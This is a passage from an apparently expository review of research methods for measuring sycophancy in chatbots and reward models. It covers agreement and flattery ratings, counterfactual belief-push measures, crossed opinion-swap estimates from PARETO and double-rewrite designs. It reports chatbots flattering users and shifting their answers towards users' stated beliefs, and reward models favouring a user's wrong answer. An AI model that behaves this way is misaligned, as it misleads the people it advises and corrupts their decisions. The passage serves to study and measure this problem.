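Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measure agreement and praise separately. Participants in their experiment faced decisions such as how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, said which way they were leaning, and in most cases then discussed the choice with a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 gave each conversation two ratings from 1 to 9, one for agreement (clearly disagreeing to strongly agreeing) and one for flattery (very critical to very flattering).

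Their main measure of how one-sided the advice was is the share of the chatbot's arguments that support the participant's leaning. A codebook lists 201 considerations that favour one side or the other, and the model marks which ones the chatbot raised. In a task about how much paid work to take on, for example, high pay favours doing more and boredom favours doing less.

Their sample transcripts show why one measure cannot replace another. A participant who was leaning towards contributing little to a shared fund heard three arguments on each side, but the conversation still scored 6 for agreement. It scored a neutral 5 for flattery. Counting arguments also ignores emphasis. In the studio answer, the warning about clients and the remark about recruitment each count as one argument, though the warning might decide the matter.

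Four research assistants rated a sample of 160 conversations, which gives a rare comparison of how well people agree with each other and with a model:

| Measure | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same judgement on whether an argument appeared | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| Correlation of flattery ratings | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of agreement ratings | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because people marked about 31% of the listed arguments as present, and two people marking that many at random would agree 57% of the time. The model's figure can be higher because people make mistakes too. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate that a model that is right 93% of the time and people who are right 84% of the time would produce roughly these rates.

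A correlation of 0.22 means that one person's flattery rating is a poor predictor of another's. If raters' errors are independent and equally large, a regression of votes on one person's flattery ratings would recover only about 22% of the true slope. Averaging four people's ratings would raise this to about 53%. For one person's agreement ratings, the figure is 42%, so noise alone could make praise appear to matter less than agreement.

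People and the model also used the scales differently. For conversations with the standard chatbot, the model's average ratings were 7.5 for agreement and 6.3 for flattery, while the human averages were 5.8 and 5.4. Both gave higher ratings to a chatbot instructed to be more supportive, so they detected the same difference, but they disagreed about how flattering the standard chatbot was.

A scale with more points does not necessarily give more detail. In *The Granularity Gap*, an audit of Google's Gemini models, Keough (2026) had four language models score sycophancy from 1 to 5. They chose 2 or 4 in at most 3.3% of their votes because the instructions described only 1, 3 and 5, so in practice the scale had three points. Human raters agreed moderately on whether an answer was sycophantic (chance-corrected agreement of 0.58) but poorly on how sycophantic it was (0.21). This was a weak test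 of human agreement, since the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other person.

### Scores that rise with length

Keough also compared the sycophancy scores with answer length in a sample of 1,200 answers. The overall rank correlation was +0.18, but it varied widely between kinds of prompt. It was positive in six of the seven categories, including +0.55 when users invoked authority to press a false statement and +0.51 when they proposed something unethical. In the seventh, "egotistical validation", users demand praise for their intellect or abilities. The correlation there was −0.16 because the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive.

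The correlations may be positive because the scoring models rate longer answers as more sycophantic regardless of content, or because longer answers contain more sycophancy, since praise adds words. Keough could not separate these explanations, but notes that a pure bias towards length should have produced a positive correlation everywhere.

The explanation determines whether controlling for length corrects the estimated premium or, as in the earlier examples with mediators, removes part of the effect. Because the correlation is negative for demands for praise, a single correction for the whole dataset could also adjust some answers in the wrong direction. Length should affect Conlon and Schwardmann's share of supporting arguments less than it affects a raw count, because a longer answer has room for more arguments on both sides.

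### Whether the user's opinion changed the answer

All these measures describe an answer's text. *THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on editing models to reduce sycophancy, instead defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user's stated belief. Under this counterfactual definition, a model that agrees with the user is not sycophantic if it would have given the same answer without the stated belief.

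They put each multiple-choice question into four matched forms. The question either includes the user's belief or leaves it out, and the supplied answer either agrees with that belief or opposes it. Comparing forms with the same supplied answer shows what the belief changes inside the model. To measure the effect on the model's choice, they leave the answer open and calculate:

s = score of the agreeing option − score of the opposing option

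belief push = s with the belief − s without it

The scores are the model's raw outputs for each option, so s is the log-odds of choosing the agreeing option over the opposing one. In one invented case, s is 0.4 with or without the belief, so the model is more likely to agree than disagree, but the belief push is zero. In another, s rises from −1.0 without the belief to −0.2 with it, so the model is still more likely to disagree, but the belief has pushed it 0.8 towards agreement. An agreement code would count only the first case as agreeing, while the counterfactual measure would count only the second case as sycophantic.

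ELEPHANT's code for moral sycophancy applies a similar idea to advice. Researchers present the same conflict from each side in turn and check whether the model tells both people they are in the right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of excess, because supporting both sides requires inconsistent moral judgements.

A change in the answer may also be reasonable. The studio owner knows the clients, so their confidence is some evidence that the clients will stay. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore ask a model for a probability under three conditions: no opinion in the prompt, an unnamed third party's opinion, and the same opinion from the user. They use the shift in probability under the third party's opinion as a baseline for the effect of anyone making the claim, and attribute the further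 shift when the user makes it to sycophancy.

They also compare the model's probability with the one that follows from its own other estimates. If X is the outcome and E a piece of evidence, Bayes' rule gives:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose X is that the studio keeps all its clients, and E is that its largest client has just renewed a contract. The model puts X at 50% before the news, and thinks a renewal has a 60% chance if X is true and 30% if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 67%. The model's actual estimates, also invented, are as follows:

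| Opinion in the prompt | Model's estimate of X given E | Log-odds | Distance from 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 0.20 | 12 points |
| A third party expects X | 60% | 0.41 | 7 points |
| The user expects X | 65% | 0.62 | 2 points |

Hassani and colleagues would compare the first and last rows, which gives a shift of 0.42. About half of that shift also appears when a third party expresses the opinion, so 0.21 is specific to the user. But the user's opinion brought the model closer to the rational answer, because the model had underreacted to the contract. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason. Their baseline may understate sycophancy, since mentioning only one person's opinion can suggest that the user shares it.

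Counterfactual measures are difficult to apply to existing ratings because they require answers to a second version of each prompt, and preference datasets seldom contain one. They also measure something that raters cannot see. Two chatbots could send the studio owner identical text, one because it gives everyone that advice and the other because the owner sounded sure. Only the second was sycophantic by this definition, but a rater who sees only the text has no reason to score them differently. Estimating the agreement premium therefore requires a measure of agreement in the text. Counterfactual measures can show whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to please people, but they would miss one that flatters everyone equally.

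### Opinions and similarity that coders can't see

Users often imply an opinion without stating it. Cheng and colleagues give the example "How do I approach my difficult coworker?", where an answer can agree with the user just by taking it as given that the coworker is difficult. If the studio owner had asked only how to announce a four-day week, a grader that looks for claims might have found none, though the owner plainly supports the idea. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each preference dataset and graded only those with at least one claim, which left about 11,000 to 18,000 per dataset. Their results may not apply to requests that only imply an opinion.

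Every measure in this section also compares the answer with the user's opinion, so the score stays the same no matter who rates the answer. Suppose the rater once lost a client after closing on Fridays. The studio answer mildly contradicts the owner, but its warning matches what the rater believes. The rater might give it a high rating for agreeing with them, and that rating would look like a reward for disagreeing with the user. To detect this, researchers need to record the rater's opinion before the rater reads the answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had this information because their participants stated a leaning first and later rated their own conversations.

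Asking raters afterwards how closely an answer matched them is less reliable. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) studied similarity of speaking style, which raises the same difficulty. Crowdworkers held 314 conversations with chatbots, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked each one and how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. The two ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75 in conversations about emotional experiences and 0.67 in ones about factual topics.

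Three outsiders then rated 96 of the conversations. Their similarity ratings correlated only weakly with how much the users liked the conversations, and had no clear relationship with the users' own similarity ratings. In one conversation about moving house, the user gave 1 for both liking and similarity, while the outsiders' average was 3.67 for each.

Users may notice a similarity that outsiders miss. But the same person gave both ratings on one questionnaire, so users who enjoyed a conversation may have decided afterwards that the chatbot sounded like them. The outsiders' ratings can't show which explanation is right, because the outsiders barely agreed with each other (their chance-corrected agreement was below 0.25), and ratings that noisy would correlate weakly with almost anything. Numaya and colleagues conclude that a similar style helps to make a good impression, but their data don't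 rule out that liking the chatbot made users see similarity. The same uncertainty arises when a study asks raters how much an answer agreed with them and then uses their replies to explain their ratings.

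## Experiments that keep the answer or its stance fixed and vary whose opinion it meets

A supporter and an opponent of the four-day week can read the same 150 words in favour of it. The text agrees with only one of them, but its length, wording, layout and factual errors are the same for both. If the supporter rates it higher, differences in those features can't be the reason, so researchers don't need to measure style or decide which features of it matter.

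Designs that reverse the opinion an answer meets are called opinion swaps. There are three ways to do it, and they measure different things.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference in ratings measures |
|---|---|---|
| The reader, who now holds the opposite opinion | The prompt and the answer | The value of matching the rater |
| The opinion stated in the prompt | The answer and the rater | The value of agreeing with the user |
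| The opinion stated in the prompt, after which the model writes a new answer | The question and the rater | The value of everything the model changed |

### Changing the prompt or the answer

Changing only the prompt avoids the accuracy problem in the 18 − 12 example. A rater can see the answer "6" under a prompt from a user who wrote 5 or from one who wrote 6. The answer is correct in both cases but agrees with the user only in the second. The method works only for answers that make sense under both prompts, which rules out any that begin with "You're right".

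Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models instead of people. They kept the candidate answers to each question fixed and added a suggested answer from the user to the prompt. They used only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

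The 63% for the oldest of the five models probably overstates how much it favours agreement, because almost any added text may change its choices. When the user suggested the correct answer, which should not have affected the model's preference, it preferred that answer only 60% of the time. The result is clearer for a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, which preferred the user's answer after 58% of wrong suggestions and 99.6% of correct ones.

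With human raters, the same design could show whether people reward an answer for agreeing with a user whose opinion they don't share.

If the model writes a new answer when the user's stance changes, the experiment measures the model's sycophancy, as in the counterfactual measures described earlier. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), the prompts differ only in the user's stance, and the score depends on how much the output shifts. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) applies the idea to everyday advice with no correct answer. A model first says whether something is good or bad. A user then asks the same question while stating the opposite preference, and the new answer counts as sycophantic if it reverses the model's stance. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a grader that instead removes the user's stance and compares the new answer with the original.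 The paper's reason is that praise may be warranted, so praising language alone is poor evidence of sycophancy.

These tests need no human raters. If people rated both answers, the difference in ratings would be a total effect, because the model may have changed the answer's length and tone along with its stance. Some reversals may also be reasonable. For example, whether it is good to live alone depends partly on whether the person likes it.

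### Why a second text is needed

Giving the same text to both sides removes differences between answers, but not the effect of one side rating everything more generously. Adding a second text that argues the opposite case solves this. Suppose that each average rating is a sum:

text that takes the reader's side: q + g + δ

text that opposes the reader: q + g

Here q is how good the text seems to everyone, g is how generous the reader's group is, and δ is the premium for agreeing over opposing. The difference between the two groups is then:

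text in favour, supporters minus opponents: δ + (g of supporters − g of opponents)

text against, opponents minus supporters: δ − (g of supporters − g of opponents)

The average of these two differences, called the crossed estimate, is δ. Each subtraction uses a single text, so q cancels, and averaging cancels the difference in generosity.

The crossed estimate can still be wrong if a group especially likes a feature that is more common in the text supporting its side. For example, if opponents of the four-day week particularly like statistics, and the text against it contains more of them, the estimate will include some of the statistics' effect on ratings.

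### The crossed estimate from PARETO

Stray, Yang and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected ratings that allow this calculation. Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 disputed US policy issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they prepared ten questions, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it, and adapted nearly all of them from Reddit posts. They then generated 1,600 answers, eight to each question. Five of the eight were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one arguing for the policy, one against it, and one balanced.

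Each of the 7,434 participants covered four issues. For each one, they stated which side they were on, then read one randomly chosen answer without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so each step is worth 0.25. They aimed for about 150 words per answer and removed bold type, headings and other formatting.

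The table gives average approval across the 20 issues.

| Answer | Readers on the conservative side | Readers on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

For the conservative answers, the gap between readers who agreed and readers who didn't is 0.74 − 0.48 = 0.26. For the liberal answers, it is 0.75 − 0.47 = 0.28. The crossed premium is the average of the two gaps, 0.27, which is slightly more than one step on the five-point scale.

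Only about 19 people read each answer, but readers on both sides drew at random from the same pool of texts, so the cancellation happens on average.

In the table, the liberal side was more generous by 0.01, which is half the difference between 0.28 and 0.26. The balanced answers give the same figure. Both kinds of one-sided answer average 0.61 across the two groups, so readers as a whole did not find either kind better written. Without crossing, a single text would therefore have given nearly the right premium here, but nobody could have known that in advance. For instance, GPT's default answers scored 0.72 on the liberal side and 0.60 on the conservative side. Taken alone, that gap could reflect either a liberal slant in the answers or a general distrust of AI among conservatives. Judging by the other rows, generosity appears to explain only about 0.01 of the 0.12.

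PARETO participants judged answers to other people's questions, so it measures only congruence. An answer could match the rater's opinion while contradicting the person who wrote the Reddit post. The 0.27 therefore doesn't measure how people rate an assistant that agrees with something they have just said.

### Agreement compared with balance

The premium for agreement looks much smaller when readers' own side's answer is compared with the balanced one. Readers on the conservative side rated their own side's answer 0.74 and the balanced one 0.68, while readers on the liberal side rated theirs 0.75 and the balanced one 0.69. The difference was 0.06 in both groups, about a quarter of a step.

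This comparison uses the same readers but different texts, so it doesn't control for differences in the writing. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to state one-sided arguments directly as facts. The balanced answers had to fit an introduction, two equally long arguments and a closing paragraph on trade-offs into the same 150 words. Participants' comments on the answers they liked reflect this difference. They praised clarity or conciseness in 87% of the one-sided answers and 72% of the balanced ones, and mentioned a respectful, neutral tone in 78% of the one-sided answers and 88% of the balanced ones.

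A crossed estimate can't remove these differences, because a balanced answer has no opposite. The loss of 0.06 is the premium of agreement over balance, plus however much better or worse the one-sided texts were for other reasons. Two very different explanations fit the table equally well:

- The texts were equally good apart from their stance. The premium over balance is then 0.06, and most of the 0.27 comes from readers' dislike of being opposed.
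- A balanced answer gives readers exactly half of what they gain from agreement. The premium over balance is then about 0.135, but the balanced texts earned back 0.075 by being better in other ways.

In a smaller experiment, opposition again scored lowest, but agreement did not score highest. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or stayed balanced. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one, which scored significantly lower than each of the others. With fewer than 30 people per group, the balanced chatbot's lead over the reinforcing one could easily be due to chance. Participants complained that the opposing chatbot was rigid and changed its stance, so opposition may not be the only reason for its low score.

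The results behind PARETO's average also differ widely between issues. Moving from an agreeing to a balanced answer lowered approval by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant responded to a balanced answer with "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

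The loss almost disappears when the statement is "This AI response is fair". On average, agreement with it fell by no more than 2% from the one-sided to the balanced answers. This suggests that the agreement premium affects judgements of fairness too, because readers rated an answer that gave only their own side as at least as fair as one that gave both, while a strict judge of fairness would have rated the balanced answer much higher.

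One possible reason is the hostile media effect, a well-replicated finding that people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. The effect also shows a limit of holding the text constant, because a reader in one group may find the same words measured while a reader in the other finds them preachy. The crossed estimate includes this difference in perception, as it should if opinion causes it.

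### When the chatbot takes a side in conversation

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) used conversations instead of finished answers. They asked 1,000 people in the UK for their opinions on one of five topics, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. Each person then discussed the topic with a GPT-5 chatbot for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

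Participants' opinions were measured on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly in favour), and their ratings of the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how much each rating changed when the participant was one point more in favour.

| Rating | Chatbot argues for | Chatbot argues against | Crossed premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.23 | −0.20 | 0.43 |
| Trust | +0.29 | −0.24 | 0.53 |
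| Satisfaction | +0.22 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| Persuasiveness | +0.27 | −0.25 | 0.52 |

The two middle columns show regression slopes, in points of rating per point of opinion. The paper labels them as correlations, but they match the slopes in its appendix. The last column is the difference between the two slopes, which is the same crossed estimate as before, for people whose opinions are one point from neutral.

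Dividing the premiums by four, the length in points of a scale from 1 to 5, makes them comparable with PARETO's. The premium for trust becomes 0.13, about half of PARETO's 0.27. For the average participant, the premiums were smaller, at about 0.09 for trust and 0.06 for satisfaction. These estimates place the average participant roughly 0.7 points from neutral, because the paper's raw and standardised coefficients together imply that opinions had a standard deviation of about 0.9.

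Several differences could explain the gap. Eder and colleagues chose topics that weren't very sensitive and let participants be neutral, whereas participants in PARETO had to pick a side. Eder and colleagues also asked whether the chatbot was intelligent or reliable, which people may judge partly by how fluently it writes. Opinion and stance together explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in these four ratings.

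Because the chatbot's stance was randomly assigned, we can conclude that it caused the difference between the two conditions. But the text varied, because the chatbot replied to what each person wrote. In one sample conversation, a chatbot that shared the person's view used phrases such as "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!" In another, a chatbot that disagreed wrote "I understand why that might seem necessary, but" before objecting. These two chatbots also had different personalities, so the contrast between them isn't due to stance alone. The crossed design removes any general advantage of arguing for or against, but not the effect of encouragement that the chatbot offers only to people who agree with it. The result is therefore a total effect, which may include the effect of some praise.

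Psychologists have long found that people are drawn to others who resemble them (similarity-attraction). The experiment supports this for opinions but not for personality. Introverts rated the introverted chatbot lower than extroverts did, and both groups rated the extroverted one about equally. A general liking for similar partners therefore can't fully explain the effect of shared opinions.

The persuasiveness ratings were also a poor measure of how much a chatbot changed participants' opinions. Participants rated a chatbot as more persuasive when it shared their view, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that didn't.

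### Opinions can't be assigned at random

A researcher can choose a chatbot's stance but not a participant's beliefs. People on opposite sides of an issue may also differ in knowledge, experience or the arguments they like. If gun owners give a low rating to an answer that favours gun control, they may dislike its conclusion or may have noticed that it describes guns incorrectly.

Two findings from PARETO make broad group differences a less likely explanation. Most participants took the conservative side on some issues and the liberal side on others, so the makeup of the two groups changed from issue to issue. Age, sex, ethnicity and employment also had little relationship with approval. Neither finding rules out differences specific to one issue, as in the gun example.

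An older experiment avoided part of this problem by varying whose opinions went into an AI-written statement. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in the UK to write their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted a statement that the group might accept. For some statements, the researchers secretly withheld one or two of a group's five opinions from the model. All five people then rated their agreement with the statement and its quality, each from 1 to 7.

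People whose opinions had been left out agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on average (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 lower, and the confidence interval for that drop (−0.05 to 0.25) includes zero. The drop in agreement was significantly larger than the drop in quality ratings.

Quality is closer to what developers ask raters to judge, so the result suggests that people can disagree with a text without marking it down. But leaving out an opinion was a mild intervention. On about half of the questions, everyone in the group was already on the same side, and an excluded person could often still find their own view in the statement. If quality ratings fell by a quarter as much as agreement, the expected drop would be about 0.12, close to the observed drop. The upper end of the interval allows for a drop half as large as that in agreement. Bakker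 and colleagues also warn that people may use "quality" as a proxy for agreement.

### What raters may be rewarding

PARETO's issues depend on values, so neither side's answer is simply wrong, and actual accuracy shouldn't decide the result. Readers may still see a difference in accuracy, however. Someone who believes that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs will probably think an answer that denies this is mistaken. Their low rating would be sincere, even though it depends on their opinion. Participants mentioned factual accuracy in their comments on 26% of the one-sided answers they liked and 13% of the balanced ones. The crossed estimate counts sincere judgements of accuracy as part of the premium, along with any pleasure people take in being agreed with.

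The premium may also be smaller when people are trying to find out whether something is true. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans chatbots that checked political news headlines. One used left-leaning sources and a left-leaning persona, and the other used right-leaning ones. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, before and after using a chatbot.

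In the first of two studies, where everyone used both chatbots, trust in a headline rose by an average of 0.93 when the chatbot correctly called it true and fell by 0.78 when the chatbot correctly called it false. True headlines gained negligibly more trust when the chatbot shared the participant's politics. For false headlines, political distance from the chatbot had no significant effect.

This is only an indirect test of the agreement premium, because participants rated the headlines and not the chatbot's answers. The two chatbots had different politics but usually reached the same verdict, since both were right about most headlines. A politically similar chatbot could also contradict what the participant believed. Politics mattered more in the second study, where participants chose which chatbot to use. Among liberals, 89% picked the left-leaning one, and among conservatives, 64% picked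 the right-leaning one. People may therefore prefer a like-minded assistant even when its politics barely affect how far they accept its verdicts.

Readers may approve of an answer because it includes their view, even if it doesn't say that view is correct. In PARETO, approval was strongly related to agreement with the statement "This AI response includes my view". The opposing answers both argued against the reader and left out the reader's side, so the 0.27 loss combines both effects. The small loss from agreement to balance would be expected if being left out matters most, although better writing in the balanced answers could also explain it. An answer that presents both sides at equal length and then endorses one would help separate these explanations, because it would include every reader's view but endorse the view of only half of them.

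## Experiments that rewrite an answer to change one property

A researcher can take a balanced answer and add a sentence at the end that endorses one side. The two versions form a rewrite pair, and if the edit changed nothing else, the endorsement explains any difference in their ratings. Rewriting can also measure the effect of praise, which opinion swaps can't do because a compliment to the user remains a compliment whatever the reader thinks about the four-day week.

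Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, give a mathematical reason for editing answers instead of just collecting more scores. They prove that when quality and a superficial feature both influence a panel of AI judges, it may be impossible to tell which pattern in the scores reflects quality, even with unlimited scores. Scoring the same answer before and after an edit provides the comparison needed to tell the patterns apart.

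### Making and checking a pair

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a compliment adds to the ratings of answers about the four-day week. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an answer and record whether it contains a compliment.
2. Have a language model add a compliment or remove the existing one, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. Check that only one version contains the compliment, and that both make the same claims in a similar length and tone. Discard pairs that fail.
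4. Collect ratings of both versions from the same kind of rater. Either each rater compares the two versions, or chance decides which one each rater sees.

The instruction to change nothing else affects both the length and the wording of the rewrites. *TD-DPO* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write pairs of replies for training a clinical autism intervention chatbot to be less sycophantic. Without the instruction to make minimal edits, the replies meant to be preferred were 40% longer and those meant to be rejected were 19% longer. The pairs also differed in many words unrelated to sycophancy.

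Shin and Sala keep only the edited answers that pass programmed checks, and their instruction for shortening an answer requires the claims, sentiment and numbers to stay the same. A program can compare numbers reliably, but it may not detect that a claim has become milder.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, measured how well language models make such edits. To find out which behaviours reward models favour, they added a behaviour to one answer and removed it from another. In one method, the editing model received only an instruction. In the other, a model first confirmed that the behaviour distinguished the two answers and marked the relevant passages. Two AI judges then scored the edits from 1 to 10, giving high scores to edits that changed the behaviour and little else.

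| Judge | Edit | Instruction only | Passages marked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Add | 9.38 | 9.60 |
| GPT-5-mini | Remove | 7.97 | 9.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Add | 9.44 | 9.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Remove | 8.43 | 9.19 |

Removing a behaviour was harder than adding one, perhaps because a behaviour can be spread through a whole answer. Marking the passages where the behaviour appeared removed most of this difference. The test used only 50 pairs of answers, and GPT-5-mini judged its own edits.

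One published example shows how an edit can change more than the intended property. The question is "Why can cattle fly?", and the original answer contradicts itself about whether they can. An edit meant to make the answer more direct inserted "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward model's score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the edit also made the answer state the correct fact clearly for the first time. Either change may have raised the score.

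### Why one rewrite is not enough

Language models tend to tidy a text as they edit it. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when they asked it to change something else. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of the tidying as well as the intended change.

Their method, RATE, removes this error with a second rewrite, which reverses the first. The researcher compares the two rewrites with each other and ignores the original. Suppose that the original answer disagrees with the user, that b is its rating apart from polish, and that agreement adds δ. Let p be the value of the original's polish and r the value of the polish that any rewritten text has. The ratings are:

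original, disagrees: b + p

first rewrite, agrees: b + δ + r

second rewrite, disagrees again: b + r

Subtracting the original's rating from the first rewrite's gives δ + (r − p), which includes the added polish, while subtracting the second rewrite's rating from the first's gives δ. The researcher doesn't need to know what the rewriting changed, as long as it left both rewrites equally polished on average.

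In the invented numbers below, agreement adds 4 points out of 100 and rewriting adds 5 points of polish.

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original disagrees | 58 | 67 | 63 | 67 − 58 = 9 | 67 − 63 = 4 |
| Original agrees | 62 | 63 | 67 | 62 − 63 = −1 | 67 − 63 = 4 |

If each answer is rewritten only once, the same preference makes agreement appear to raise ratings a lot or lower them slightly, depending on which answers the researcher starts with. The errors would cancel if the dataset had equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing answers and all were equally clumsy, but in real data one group is often larger or worse written.

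Reber and colleagues tested the method by measuring the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant raised the reward to −5.6, and a second rewrite that restored the vowel left it at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as they added more typos, but the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

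The second rewrite also helps check whether rewriting changes anything besides the intended property. Reversing the sentiment of answers from HH-RLHF and then restoring it did not return the rewards to their original distribution, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment. The extra rewriting is cheap compared with paying raters; rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

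As a different safeguard, He and colleagues count a behaviour as rewarded only if adding it to the lower-scoring answer raises the reward and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers the reward. In the invented example, agreement would meet only the first condition, because adding it would raise the rating by 9 points but removing it would also raise the rating, by 1 point. This rule avoids attributing the effect of polish to agreement, but it can miss a real effect that is smaller than the effect of the polish.

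### When two rewrites still give the wrong answer

The two rewrites must have the same polish on average, and polish must add the same amount to the rating whether or not the answer agrees. Reber and colleagues state both assumptions and say they are sufficient for the method to work. The table uses the same invented 4-point premium to show what happens when these assumptions fail.

| Problem | Estimate if the original disagrees | Estimate if the original agrees |
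|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Rewriting towards agreement also adds encouragement worth 2 points | 6 | 6 |
| Each rewrite adds another 3 points of polish | 1 | 7 |
| Agreement is worth 7 points in clumsy answers but 4 in polished ones | 4 | 4 |

When a model rewrites an answer to change whether it agrees with the user, the most likely problem is that it also changes how encouraging the answer is. It may add "Great idea" when rewriting to agree, and an apology or a longer explanation when rewriting to disagree. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel out, and starting from a different set of answers won't reveal them.

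Changes that accumulate with each rewrite cause a different error. A model can correct a typo only once, but it may lengthen a text every time it rewrites it. The second rewrite is then longer than the first, so the sign of the error depends on which kind of answer the experiment started from. Comparing the two columns would reveal the problem, although a real difference between the two kinds of answer could produce the same pattern.

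In the last row, raters forgive clumsy writing in answers that agree with them. The estimate of 4 is correct for polished text but too low for the original answers, where agreement raises ratings by 7. This difference may matter little for current chatbots, whose answers are already polished, but may matter more for comments written by people.

### Deleting a compliment and reversing a stance

Praise is easier to isolate than agreement because a compliment can often be deleted without touching the rest of the answer. These invented replies to the owner of a design studio show the difference:

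| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | You've clearly thought hard about this. A four-day week would make it easier to recruit, so I'd announce it. |
| Compliment deleted | A four-day week would make it easier to recruit, so I'd announce it. |
| Stance reversed | You've clearly thought hard about this. A four-day week would leave clients without replies on Fridays, so I'd hold off. |

Removing the compliment leaves the claim about recruitment and the advice the same. A program can confirm that every remaining word is unchanged, so neither accuracy nor the quality of the argument can explain a difference in ratings. Reversing the stance, however, also replaces the argument about recruitment with one about clients. Raters who prefer the original may like its advice or just find the recruitment argument more convincing.

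Deleting a compliment also shortens the answer. Keough, who found that sycophancy scores were related to length, recommends that future studies hold length fixed by design. A researcher could do this by replacing the compliment with a neutral sentence of equal length, such as "You're asking about a shorter workweek." Raters might find that sentence pointless, so a third version with neither sentence would help show whether they were rewarding the compliment or objecting to the filler.

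The same edit can also test whether raters care if praise is deserved. According to *Sycophantic Praise*, whether praise is deserved depends on the quality of the work and the user's expected ability. A researcher could add the same compliment to answers about strong and weak business plans. If the compliment raised ratings equally for both, raters would be rewarding praise regardless of merit.

For agreement, one compromise is to keep the reasons and change only the conclusion. Both versions could mention recruitment and clients, with one ending "On balance, I'd announce it" and the other "On balance, I'd hold off." This keeps the factual claims the same, but it measures only a mild form of agreement. One conclusion may also fit the reasons better, making the other version seem less coherent. Showing both versions to supporters and opponents and taking the crossed estimate would remove that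 difference if both groups judged coherence the same way.

Researchers also differ on what should stay fixed. Reber and colleagues want two answers that are identical except for one property, which would measure that property's direct effect. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe an ideal edit that also includes any changes the property would cause in the rest of the answer, which would measure its total effect. If disagreeing requires an explanation, for example, the ideal edit adds one. They acknowledge that language models only approximate this ideal.

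### Agreeable rewrites judged by people and models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied RATE to sycophancy in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to be more agreeable by validating the user's view and echoing their language. A second rewrite removed the agreeable language. Three crowdworkers compared the two rewrites of each answer, and the majority choice won.

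People chose the agreeable version about half the time, and four reward models chose it slightly less often. Three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it about 75–85% of the time when asked which answer was better. That is a log-odds advantage of 1.1 to 1.7, compared with roughly zero among people. These three models were therefore poor substitutes for human raters in this experiment.

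The human result is only weak evidence that people place no value on agreement. If agreement gave an answer an advantage of 0.2 in log-odds, each person would choose it 55% of the time, and a majority of three would choose it about 57% of the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss an advantage of that size.

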